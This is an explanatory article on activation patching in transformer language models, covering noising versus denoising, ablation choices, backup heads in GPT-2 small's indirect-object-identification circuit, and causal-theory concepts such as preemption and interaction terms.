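# Interpreting activation patching in transformers: the pathways a model uses and the capacity it holds in reserve

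## What activation patching measures, and what it leaves undecided

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect a particular output. An experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces an activation (an intermediate value the network computes) with another value, usually from a run on a different input, and records how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations. Researchers use it mostly on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

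The last of these names comes from statistics, where mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability research in these terms, with the prompt as the cause, the model's prediction as the outcome, and the component under study as the intermediate variable. According to the survey, people run such studies to explain a behaviour, to test a guess about how the model produces it, or to locate an ability in order to edit it.

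Those purposes usually concern the model's ordinary run, meaning its pass over an input with nothing inside it altered, but a patching result describes an altered model. A component can have a large effect under a patch because it carries the behaviour in the ordinary run, or only because it can carry the behaviour once something else has changed. It can also have a small effect even though it carries most of the behaviour in the ordinary run. This can happen because of how the parts of a transformer connect.

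### The residual stream and the route around every component

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next, and much patching work builds on that description. Each layer takes its input from the vectors at the token positions, computes something, and adds the results back to those vectors. At any depth, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing, but it carries information between layers, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless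 a later layer cancels it.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a "query" vector from that position with "key" vectors from the same position and the earlier ones, which gives each of them a weight. It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities for the next token.

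One layer of the network therefore does this:

*stream after = stream before + sum of the head outputs + MLP output*

The "stream before" term is the important one for patching. Overwriting one head's output changes one term in the sum, while the stream from below and the outputs of the layer's other heads pass on unchanged. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) points out that this gives every component in a transformer a bypass, whatever the task and however well the model has learned it. Later layers receive a mixture in which the patched component reflects one input and the rest reflects another. Because those layers are nonlinear, we generally can't divide the resulting output into the component's share and the rest.

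Later components compute their outputs from the altered residual stream, so they may also behave differently, and the change in the model's output includes the effect of their response.

### One experiment, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual experiment with a factual example. The clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the right answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is a matched prompt that does not produce that behaviour, in this case "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. The experiment then runs the model three times.

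1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite that component's activation with the stored value from the first run, and let everything after it proceed as usual.

If the third run favours "Paris" where the second favoured "Rome", the patched activation carried information that matters for the answer. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0 means the model gives both cities equal probability and 2.3 means odds of about ten to one for Paris. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, such as a component that makes place names in general more likely. Zhang and Nanda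 recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer.

To compare results across prompts, they rescale the logit difference (LD) by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

*score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)*

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result. If the logit difference were +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and +2 after the patch, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75. Scores can fall below 0, when the patched activation pushes towards the wrong answer, or rise above 1. Intermediate scores can be ambiguous. In this example, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit difference of zero, which a patch can produce by removing the evidence for Rome without adding any for Paris. Looking at the two logits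 separately shows whether this has happened.

Experimenters repeat the third run for each component of interest, average the scores over many prompt pairs and plot them as a map of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting coarsely, with the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before patching single heads. They also stress that the map shows only what differs between the two prompts. For example, if both answers are cities, a component that only contributes "the answer is a city" has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect even if the model relies on it heavily.

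### Noising, denoising and ablation

The experiment above is an example of denoising: the model runs on the corrupted prompt, and one component gets its value from the clean run. Noising goes the other way. The model runs on the clean prompt, one component gets its value from the corrupted run, and the experimenter looks at how much of the behaviour is lost. Write *a* for the clean prompt, *a′* for the corrupted one and *M* for the component, and let *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) be the logit difference when the model runs on *a* with *M* held at its value from *a′*. Then:

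*denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)*

*noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))*

Denoising and noising swap the same pair of activations, and both effects are positive when the component helps. But denoising makes the swap in a corrupted network and noising makes it in a clean one, so the two effects can differ greatly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both for one attention head, used in the example below, in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. On the same thousand prompt pairs, the denoising effect was 2.575 and the noising effect was 0.294.

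Ablation is the broader practice of replacing an activation to remove the information it carries about the current input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning to the rest of the network, and a component's output may never be near zero in ordinary runs. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, which keeps whatever is constant across that dataset and removes what varies. Resample ablation uses the component's value from another input. When that input is the matched corrupted prompt, resample ablation is the same operation as noising. Mueller and colleagues warn that these are conceptually distinct interventions and will identify different components as influential, so a report that ablating head X reduces performance by some amount is incomplete without the replacement used.

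### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-studied case in this literature is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs this task. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model gave the indirect object ("Mary") a higher logit than the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

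The task suits patching because contrasting prompts are easy to construct. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the sentence is still an IOI prompt, but the right answer changes to "John". If three unrelated names fill the three slots, no name repeats and the sentence no longer has a single right answer. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names for their ablations, replacing a head's output with its mean over those prompts. They preferred this to zero ablation because later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset, and because zero ablation gave noisy results. They did not average over IOI prompts because a name always repeats in them, so the mean would have preserved the information the model needs for the task.

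A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven groups, that together do roughly this. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, both numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Job on the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H9, L9H6, L10H0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
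| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the last position, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
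| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" with the help of that record, and supply a signal like that of the duplicate-token heads |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Add little in the ordinary run; take over copying when the name movers are gone |

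Read from the earliest layers to the latest, the table describes a single process. Early heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. The S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name movers. The name movers would otherwise attend to either name, but the signal makes them attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever they attend to.

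Some entries are less certain than others. L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have blurred attention patterns. Wang and colleagues chose the backup group by a cut-off on effect size, and only four of its eight members behave much like name movers. The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues needed more than the three-run experiment to produce this map. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a finer method that changes what one component sends to another while holding the other heads fixed. The plain method would have shown much less. When Zhang and Nanda used it to patch one head at a time over 500 prompts, changing the second "John" to "Mary" in the corrupted version, only one of the three name movers stood out from the background by their criterion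 of two standard deviations. Readers can try the analysis with *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that attempts to replicate it using TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the answer to the output, then removed all three at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, a smaller drop than they had expected.

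Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran the same test with zero ablation and their own prompts, and their figures show the oddity clearly. The ordinary run has a logit difference of 2.57, which is lower than the 3.56 of Wang and colleagues, and the two sets of numbers should not be mixed. They then calculated how much of the 2.57 each head writes directly, measured as how far the vector it adds at the last position pushes the right name's logit above the wrong one's. The three name movers together write 2.52, the eight backups write 0.57, and the other 133 heads write −0.77. The non-head parts of the model make up the small remainder.

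The three name movers wrote nearly all of the model's logit difference, so removing them while everything else stayed the same should reduce it to about 0.05, leaving the model close to guessing between the two names. Gong and colleagues measured 2.29 after the removal. The odds in favour of the right name fell only from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

The direct contribution of 2.52 and the measured loss of 0.28 are both correct. The first measures what the name movers contribute in the ordinary run, and the second measures the net effect of removing them, after other heads have changed what they write. The name movers are part of a *used pathway*, a route through the network that carries the behaviour on the inputs studied when there is no intervention. The heads that compensate for their removal have a *latent capacity*, an ability to carry the behaviour under some intervention, whether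 or not they do so in the ordinary run. Looking only at the loss of 0.28 would make the name movers seem unimportant, and studying only the damaged model would overstate how much the backup heads do in the intact one.

This confusion causes practical problems. An explanation based only on ablation scores can leave out the heads that produce the answer, and a monitor that tracks only those heads will miss the behaviour when other components produce it. An engineer who tries to remove a behaviour by deleting the components that carry it may find that the model still performs it almost as well.

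## Four claims that one patching result can be taken to support

An experimenter who patches a component and sees the output change can go on to make any of four claims:

1. The component carries the behaviour in the ordinary run.
2. Removing the component breaks the behaviour.
3. Inserting the component's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the behaviour.
4. The component could carry the behaviour if other parts failed, or if an intervention drove it.

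Each claim rests on comparing a different pair of runs. For the claim about removal, the pair is the ordinary run and a run in which noising or some other ablation has removed the component's clean activation and everything after it is free to respond. For the claim about insertion, the pair is the corrupted run and the same run after denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is "necessary to maintain" the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is "sufficient to restore" it. They warn that neither result implies the other.

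Claims about ordinary use and about capacity need a further intervention. To measure how much a component contributes in the ordinary run, the experimenter has to remove its output while holding the outputs of later components fixed at their values from that run. Measuring what the component could contribute requires disturbing something else first, then comparing the disturbed run with and without the component.

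### A network small enough to work by hand

An invented network with two components is enough to pull the four claims apart. Call the components P, for primary, and B, for backup. Their outputs add up, as the outputs of attention heads do:

*output = P + B*

P is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B reads a signal *s*, which is also 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B reads P as well, and a high P holds it down:

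*B = max(0, 0.8s − 0.7P)*

On the clean prompt B is therefore 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, and the output is 2.2. On the corrupted prompt everything is 0.

| Run | P | s | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no patch | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Corrupted prompt, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising P | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Noising B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Noising P and B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
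| Denoising B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Noising P with B held at 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

P contributes 2.0 of the output's 2.2, but noising P lowers the output by only 0.6. P normally suppresses B, so when P is noised, B rises from 0.2 to 1.6 and makes up most of the loss. If B is held at its usual 0.2, noising P lowers the output by the full 2.0, to 0.2.

B's capacity appears only after P has gone. With P noised, the output is 1.6 if B is free to respond and 0 if B is noised as well, so B can carry 1.6, although it carries 0.2 in the ordinary run. Subtracting the right pairs of outputs gives one number for each claim:

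| Quantity | How to measure it | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the ordinary run | Noise it, holding the other component at its ordinary value | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Damage from removal | Noise it and let the other component respond | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Recovery from insertion | Denoise it | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Capacity when the other component is gone | Noise the other component, then compare runs with and without this one | 2.0 | 1.6 |

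Patching B alone gives 0.2 with either noising or denoising. An experimenter who patched components only one at a time would see no sign that B can produce almost three quarters of the output.

Denoising does not reliably measure ordinary use, although the two match for P, at 2.0. Inserting the clean value of the signal *s* into the corrupted run leaves P at 0, so nothing suppresses B, and B writes 1.6, which restores 73% of the clean output. But in the clean run, *s* affects the output only through B, and noising it lowers the output by 0.2, or 9%. The insertion activates a route that the ordinary run barely uses, because it supplies the signal for B without P, which normally accompanies it.

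GPT-2 small behaves similarly on the indirect object task. Like P, the name mover L9H9 has a much larger effect under denoising than under noising. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the eight documented backup heads' total contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total from the other 133 heads rose about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, so compensation in a real network can extend well beyond the heads that researchers have labelled as backups.

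The label "backup head" can also be applied too broadly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that the noising effect of the backup head L10H2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are ablated. For three other heads in the backup group (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10), the effect changes by 0.02 at most. A claim that a particular head stands in for the name movers therefore requires measuring that head's effect both with the name movers intact and with them ablated.

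### Why a plain "but for" test fails

Noising P applies a test of causation used in law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has adopted this test, and the counterfactual theory of causation behind it, without allowing for its known failures. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a glass bottle.

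In one version both rocks arrive together, and either would have broken the bottle alone. This is *overdetermination*, in which an effect has several causes at once, each sufficient without the others. In the other version Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and so prevents a second from producing it. In both versions, without one throw the other would still break the bottle, so neither is a cause under the "but for" test. That is plainly wrong for preemption, since Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

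Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, along with an effect that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the later layers together compensated for about 70% of what the ablation removed. The proportion is the same in the two-component network, where B makes up 1.4 of the 2.0 that P stops writing.

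Mueller's claim that simple ablation will find the preempting component and miss only the backup is true when the compensation is partial. Suppose instead that compensation is complete, with *B = max(0, s − P)*. B is 0 on the clean prompt and the output is 2. Noising P raises B to 2 and leaves the output at 2, so ablation finds neither component. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model of this kind, in which the second term is zero when the first has its ordinary value and otherwise replaces it exactly. Single ablations would miss the most important heads in such a network, but they find them in practice because real compensation tends to be incomplete.

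Mueller argues that these puzzles about events that either happen or do not still apply to neural networks, even though effects there come in degrees and P gets a score of 0.6, because researchers usually turn the scores into a yes or no by keeping the components above some cut-off and calling them the circuit. With a cut-off of 1.0 on the noising effect, the circuit for the two-component network would be empty, even though noising both components removes the whole output.

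### Holding the backup at its actual value

Philosophers and computer scientists who work on *actual causation*, the question of what caused one particular event, have tried to repair the test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from a model in which equations fix each variable's value from the values of others. Let *X* be a variable, or a set of variables, with actual value *x*. Then *X = x* is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

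- *X = x* and the event both actually happened.
- There is some set *W* of other variables, and some alternative value *x′*, such that the event does not happen when *X* is *x′* and the variables in *W* keep the values they actually had.
- *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If *W* is empty, the second condition is the plain "but for" test. When *X* contains several variables, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. The set *W*, its values and the alternative *x′* together form a *witness*.

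To apply this to preemption, we need a model that includes whether each rock hits as well as whether each child throws. Billy's rock hits only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks without it whichever other facts we hold fixed. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed the variables in *W* to take values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and so needed an extra condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause.

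The two-component network has the structure of the preemption story. Halpern's definition is about events, so let the event be that the output is above 1, and let 0 be the alternative value for each component. Setting P to 0 leaves the output at 1.6, still above 1, so P fails the "but for" test. Setting P to 0 while B keeps its actual value of 0.2 lowers the output to 0.2. P's value of 2 is therefore an actual cause, with the frozen B as part of the witness. B's value of 0.2 is not a cause, because setting B to 0 leaves the output at 2.0, whether or not P or *s* is frozen. P and B together are not a cause either, because P alone is enough, so the pair is not minimal.

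This justifies freezing a backup when the claim is about ordinary use. It also means B has to be frozen at 0.2, the value it wrote in the ordinary run, rather than at the 1.6 it reaches after the patch.

Freezing later components can also reverse a ranking in a real model. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored groups of heads in GPT-2 small by noising. The backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14. When the score included runs with later components held at their clean values, the primary name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

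### What the definition leaves to the experimenter

Whether B counts as a cause depends on the cut-off that defines the event. If the event is an output above 2.1, removing B alone prevents it, so B is a cause along with P. If the event is an output above 0.1, removing P with B frozen leaves 0.2 and removing B leaves 2.0. Neither removal prevents the event, so only the two together count as a cause. In an example from Halpern with the same pattern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause, and if it takes 50, the two companies are jointly the cause.

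*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) finds that what counts as a cause also depends on what else could have happened. Suppose Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's definition, if Julie could have given nothing, her dose is the cause of Bob's death and Jane's is not part of any cause. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, Jane's dose becomes part of the cause, even though both women act the same way in each case.

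In a patching experiment, the alternative is the replacement value. If a mean ablation sets P to 0.9 instead of 0 while B is frozen at 0.2, the output is 1.1. The event that the output is above 1 still occurs, so ablating P alone no longer prevents it. Removing B as well lowers the output to 0.9, which does prevent it. B has become part of the cause because the experimenter chose a weaker ablation for P. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that makes a causal contribution as a cause, however small the contribution. For patching, it is sensible to report the contributions themselves, 2.0 and 0.2, together with the replacement that produced them.

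A second difficulty is that freezing can create a situation that would never arise. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we keep the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. To address this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and disregards witnesses that are less normal than what actually happened.

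A network can contain the same arrangement. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that push down the token the model favours, and that push less when an ablation removes the attention output that promotes it. In an extreme case, a component writes *u* and a later one always writes the exact opposite of what the first wrote, so the output is 0. Ablating the first component changes nothing, and ablating it with the second frozen at −*u* lowers the output by *u*. A component with a perfect backup gives the same two results. The cases differ only in what the later component writes in the ordinary run, which is 0 if it is a perfect backup and −*u* if it cancels the first.

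### Two components that both write the full answer

Freezing works on preemption because one component responds to the loss of the other. It has nothing to act on when neither responds. Suppose components A and C each write 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later step caps the sum:

*output = min(2, A + C)*

The clean output is 2. Noising either A or C alone leaves it at 2, and noising both gives 0. Holding C at its ordinary value while noising A makes no difference, because C would have stayed at 2 anyway.

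Halpern's version of this case is a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. Under the modified definition, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. That result is reasonable for A and C too, because nothing in the ordinary run makes either of them the main component, and choosing one would be arbitrary.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a "degree of responsibility", proposed by Hana Chockler and Halpern in 2004, that gives each candidate a number. It is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other variables that have to change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. A matters only once C is gone, so *k* is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2, as is C's. In the network with P and B, P's responsibility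 for an output above 1 is 1, because holding B at 0.2 keeps it at its actual value, so *k* is 0.

Whether A and C count as causes or only as parts of a cause also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the network. Halpern shows this by adding variables for whether the fire was started by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. If "match only" is held at its actual value of false, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning counts as a cause by itself. The same could happen if the capping step contained separate neurons for "A only", "C only" and "both". Removing A while freezing only the "C only" neurons, which are inactive in the ordinary run, would then show A to be a cause by itself, which an experiment on A and C as whole components would not show.

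Denoising is more informative here than any amount of freezing, because inserting either A or C into the corrupted run restores the full output of 2. As a general practice, Mueller recommends both ablating active components and injecting activity into inactive ones. This combination can still miss a component. In the network with a perfect backup, B's clean activation is 0, so copying it into the corrupted run does nothing. B's effect appears only if the experimenter removes P first or injects a larger value into B.

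It is unclear how often language models contain pairs like A and C. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case, and noted that when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add, so each is still detectable. The residual stream makes this more likely because components add their outputs to it. Without the cap, A and C would produce an output of 4, and noising either would reduce it by 2. Full redundancy requires something later in the network that saturates, or a coarse measure such as whether the right answer still ranks first. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that overdetermination and preemption are both likely to be common, given how much redundancy researchers have found in neural networks.

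Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come closer to direct evidence in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They used an automated circuit search on the indirect object task and sorted the connections it found into logic gates. The OR gates, where either input is enough, mostly joined functions in nearby layers. But an OR gate fits both versions of the rock story, since in both the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws. An experimenter can find out which kind of redundancy a gate contains by removing one input and watching the activation of the other. Removing P raises B from 0.2 to 1.6, while removing A leaves C at 2.

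## Choosing the direction of the patch and the contrasting prompt

An experimenter who patches a component has to choose the wording of two prompts and decide which one the model runs on and which one supplies the replacement activation. Either choice can move the same attention head from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the effect of the patch's direction with a hypothetical component C that takes input from two earlier components, A and B. Only C connects to the output.

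In an AND gate, C works only if A and B both have their clean values. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one changes nothing, because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, C works if either A or B has its clean value. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising just one changes nothing, because the other is still clean. An experimenter who only denoises will therefore miss A and B in an AND gate, and one who only noises will miss them in an OR gate.

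*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds the ADDER gate, in which C sums its inputs and both directions find all of them. If each gate outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt, the results for A are:

| Gate | Clean run | Noising A | Denoising A | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

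In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when heads do the same job in parallel. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a made-up two-layer model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron, which make up the whole circuit, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring just the head's output or just "Peace" has no effect because the neuron needs both. Restoring the neuron alone works because its clean activation was computed from clean inputs. A strong denoising effect late in a network can therefore depend on a long chain of earlier components, none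 of which shows an effect when restored alone.

Running a circuit search in both directions can sort the connections it finds. AND connections should turn up only under noising, OR connections only under denoising, and ADDER connections under both. Chen and colleagues proposed this method and tested it on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by deleting one or two connections into the same component. Deleting one AND connection did about as much damage as deleting two. Deleting one OR connection did little, and deleting two ADDER connections did much more damage than deleting one. The method requires the two searches to keep about the same number of connections. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER connections will appear only in that search and be misclassified as AND connections.

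### The interaction term

Real heads rarely fit one gate exactly, but the difference between the two effects is still informative. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the *interaction term*, which uses four runs. With *a* as the clean prompt, *a′* as the corrupted one and *M* as the component:

*interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)*

Therefore:

*noising effect = denoising effect + interaction*

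The subtraction works for any network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain what the result means in a transformer. At the point where *M* writes to the residual stream, the stream is the sum of *M*'s output and its bypass, which for an attention head includes the other heads in its layer. Let *h* and *h′* be *M*'s output on the clean and corrupted prompts, let *r* and *r′* be the bypass on each, and let Φ(*r*, *h*) be the logit difference that the rest of the network produces from the two. The four runs are then the four possible combinations:

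| | *M* clean | *M* corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass clean** | Φ(*r*, *h*), the ordinary run | Φ(*r*, *h′*), noising |
| **Bypass corrupted** | Φ(*r′*, *h*), denoising | Φ(*r′*, *h′*), the corrupted run |

The noising effect is the difference between the two cells in the top row, and the denoising effect is the same difference in the bottom row. The interaction is how much the effect of swapping *M* changes when the bypass goes from corrupted to clean. Taking differences down the columns gives the same number, which is also how much the bypass's effect changes when *M* goes from corrupted to clean. The interaction therefore belongs to *M* and the bypass jointly, and the four runs give no reason to credit it to either alone.

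An experimenter who already patches in one direction needs only one more run per component to patch in the other, because the two unpatched runs on a given prompt pair can be reused for every component.

In GPT-2 small, the name mover head L9H9 had an average denoising effect of 2.575 and an average noising effect of 0.294 over 1,000 prompt pairs. Each pair consisted of an indirect object prompt and a second prompt built from the same template with three new, unrelated names. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head's effect is almost nine tenths smaller when the rest of the network is clean than when it is corrupted.

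The circuit described earlier suggests why. In the corrupted run, no other head copies "Mary", so L9H9's clean output supplies the answer by itself. In the clean run, other heads copy "Mary" too, and later heads can change what they write when L9H9's output changes. The primary component P in the two-component network had the same pattern, with an interaction of 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. In GPT-2 small, though, the four runs give only the total interaction of −2.281, not how much each later component contributes to it.

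### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

In causal inference, "natural indirect effect" can mean either the denoising effect or the noising effect, depending on the convention. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, defines it as the effect of changing only the intermediate variable while holding the cause at its reference value. This is the denoising effect if the corrupted prompt is the reference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which calls the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" and the noising effect the "natural indirect effect."

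One of Pearl's examples shows how much the indirect effect can depend on which definition we use. A patient takes aspirin if and only if a doctor prescribes a certain drug. The drug works only with aspirin, and we assume that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. To find the indirect effect by Pearl's definition, we withhold the drug and give the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The patient does not recover, so the indirect effect is zero. By the other definition, we give the drug and withhold the aspirin. The patient again does not recover, but we now compare them with a patient who gets both and recovers, so the whole recovery counts as an indirect effect. The drug and the aspirin form an AND gate, and its aspirin input scores 0 by Pearl's definition and 1 by the other.

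*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses names that avoid the clash, "pure" and "total" natural indirect effect.

| Prompt the model runs on | Patching term | Pearl | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Denoising effect | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect | Pure natural indirect effect |
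| Clean | Noising effect | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | Natural indirect effect | Total natural indirect effect |

The interaction has a more settled name, VanderWeele's "mediated interaction", which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes with the same four outcomes and the same signs. A paper that reports a "natural indirect effect" from patching should still state which prompt the model ran on, because the name does not specify it.

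### Which heads each direction misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions on the same 1,000 pairs. They ranked the heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
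| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | +0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | +0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
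| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising ranks the heads that write the answer too low. The extreme case is L9H6, which is the second most helpful head under denoising but ranks 142nd under noising, and noising it makes the model do better. The four backup heads that behave like name movers also fall, from between 4th and 12th under denoising to between 15th and 128th under noising.

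Denoising under-ranks the heads that the name movers depend on. Noising places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, but denoising places only L5H5 there. The corrupted prompt in these pairs has no repeated name and contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Inserting a duplicate-token head's clean output into that run signals that a name has occurred before, but at best this redirects the name movers' attention among three names unrelated to the logit difference being measured.

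The S-inhibition head L8H6 has the largest noising effect of any head in the model but a slightly negative denoising effect. The other three S-inhibition heads rank in the top ten under denoising, though their scores are only 0.13 to 0.25.

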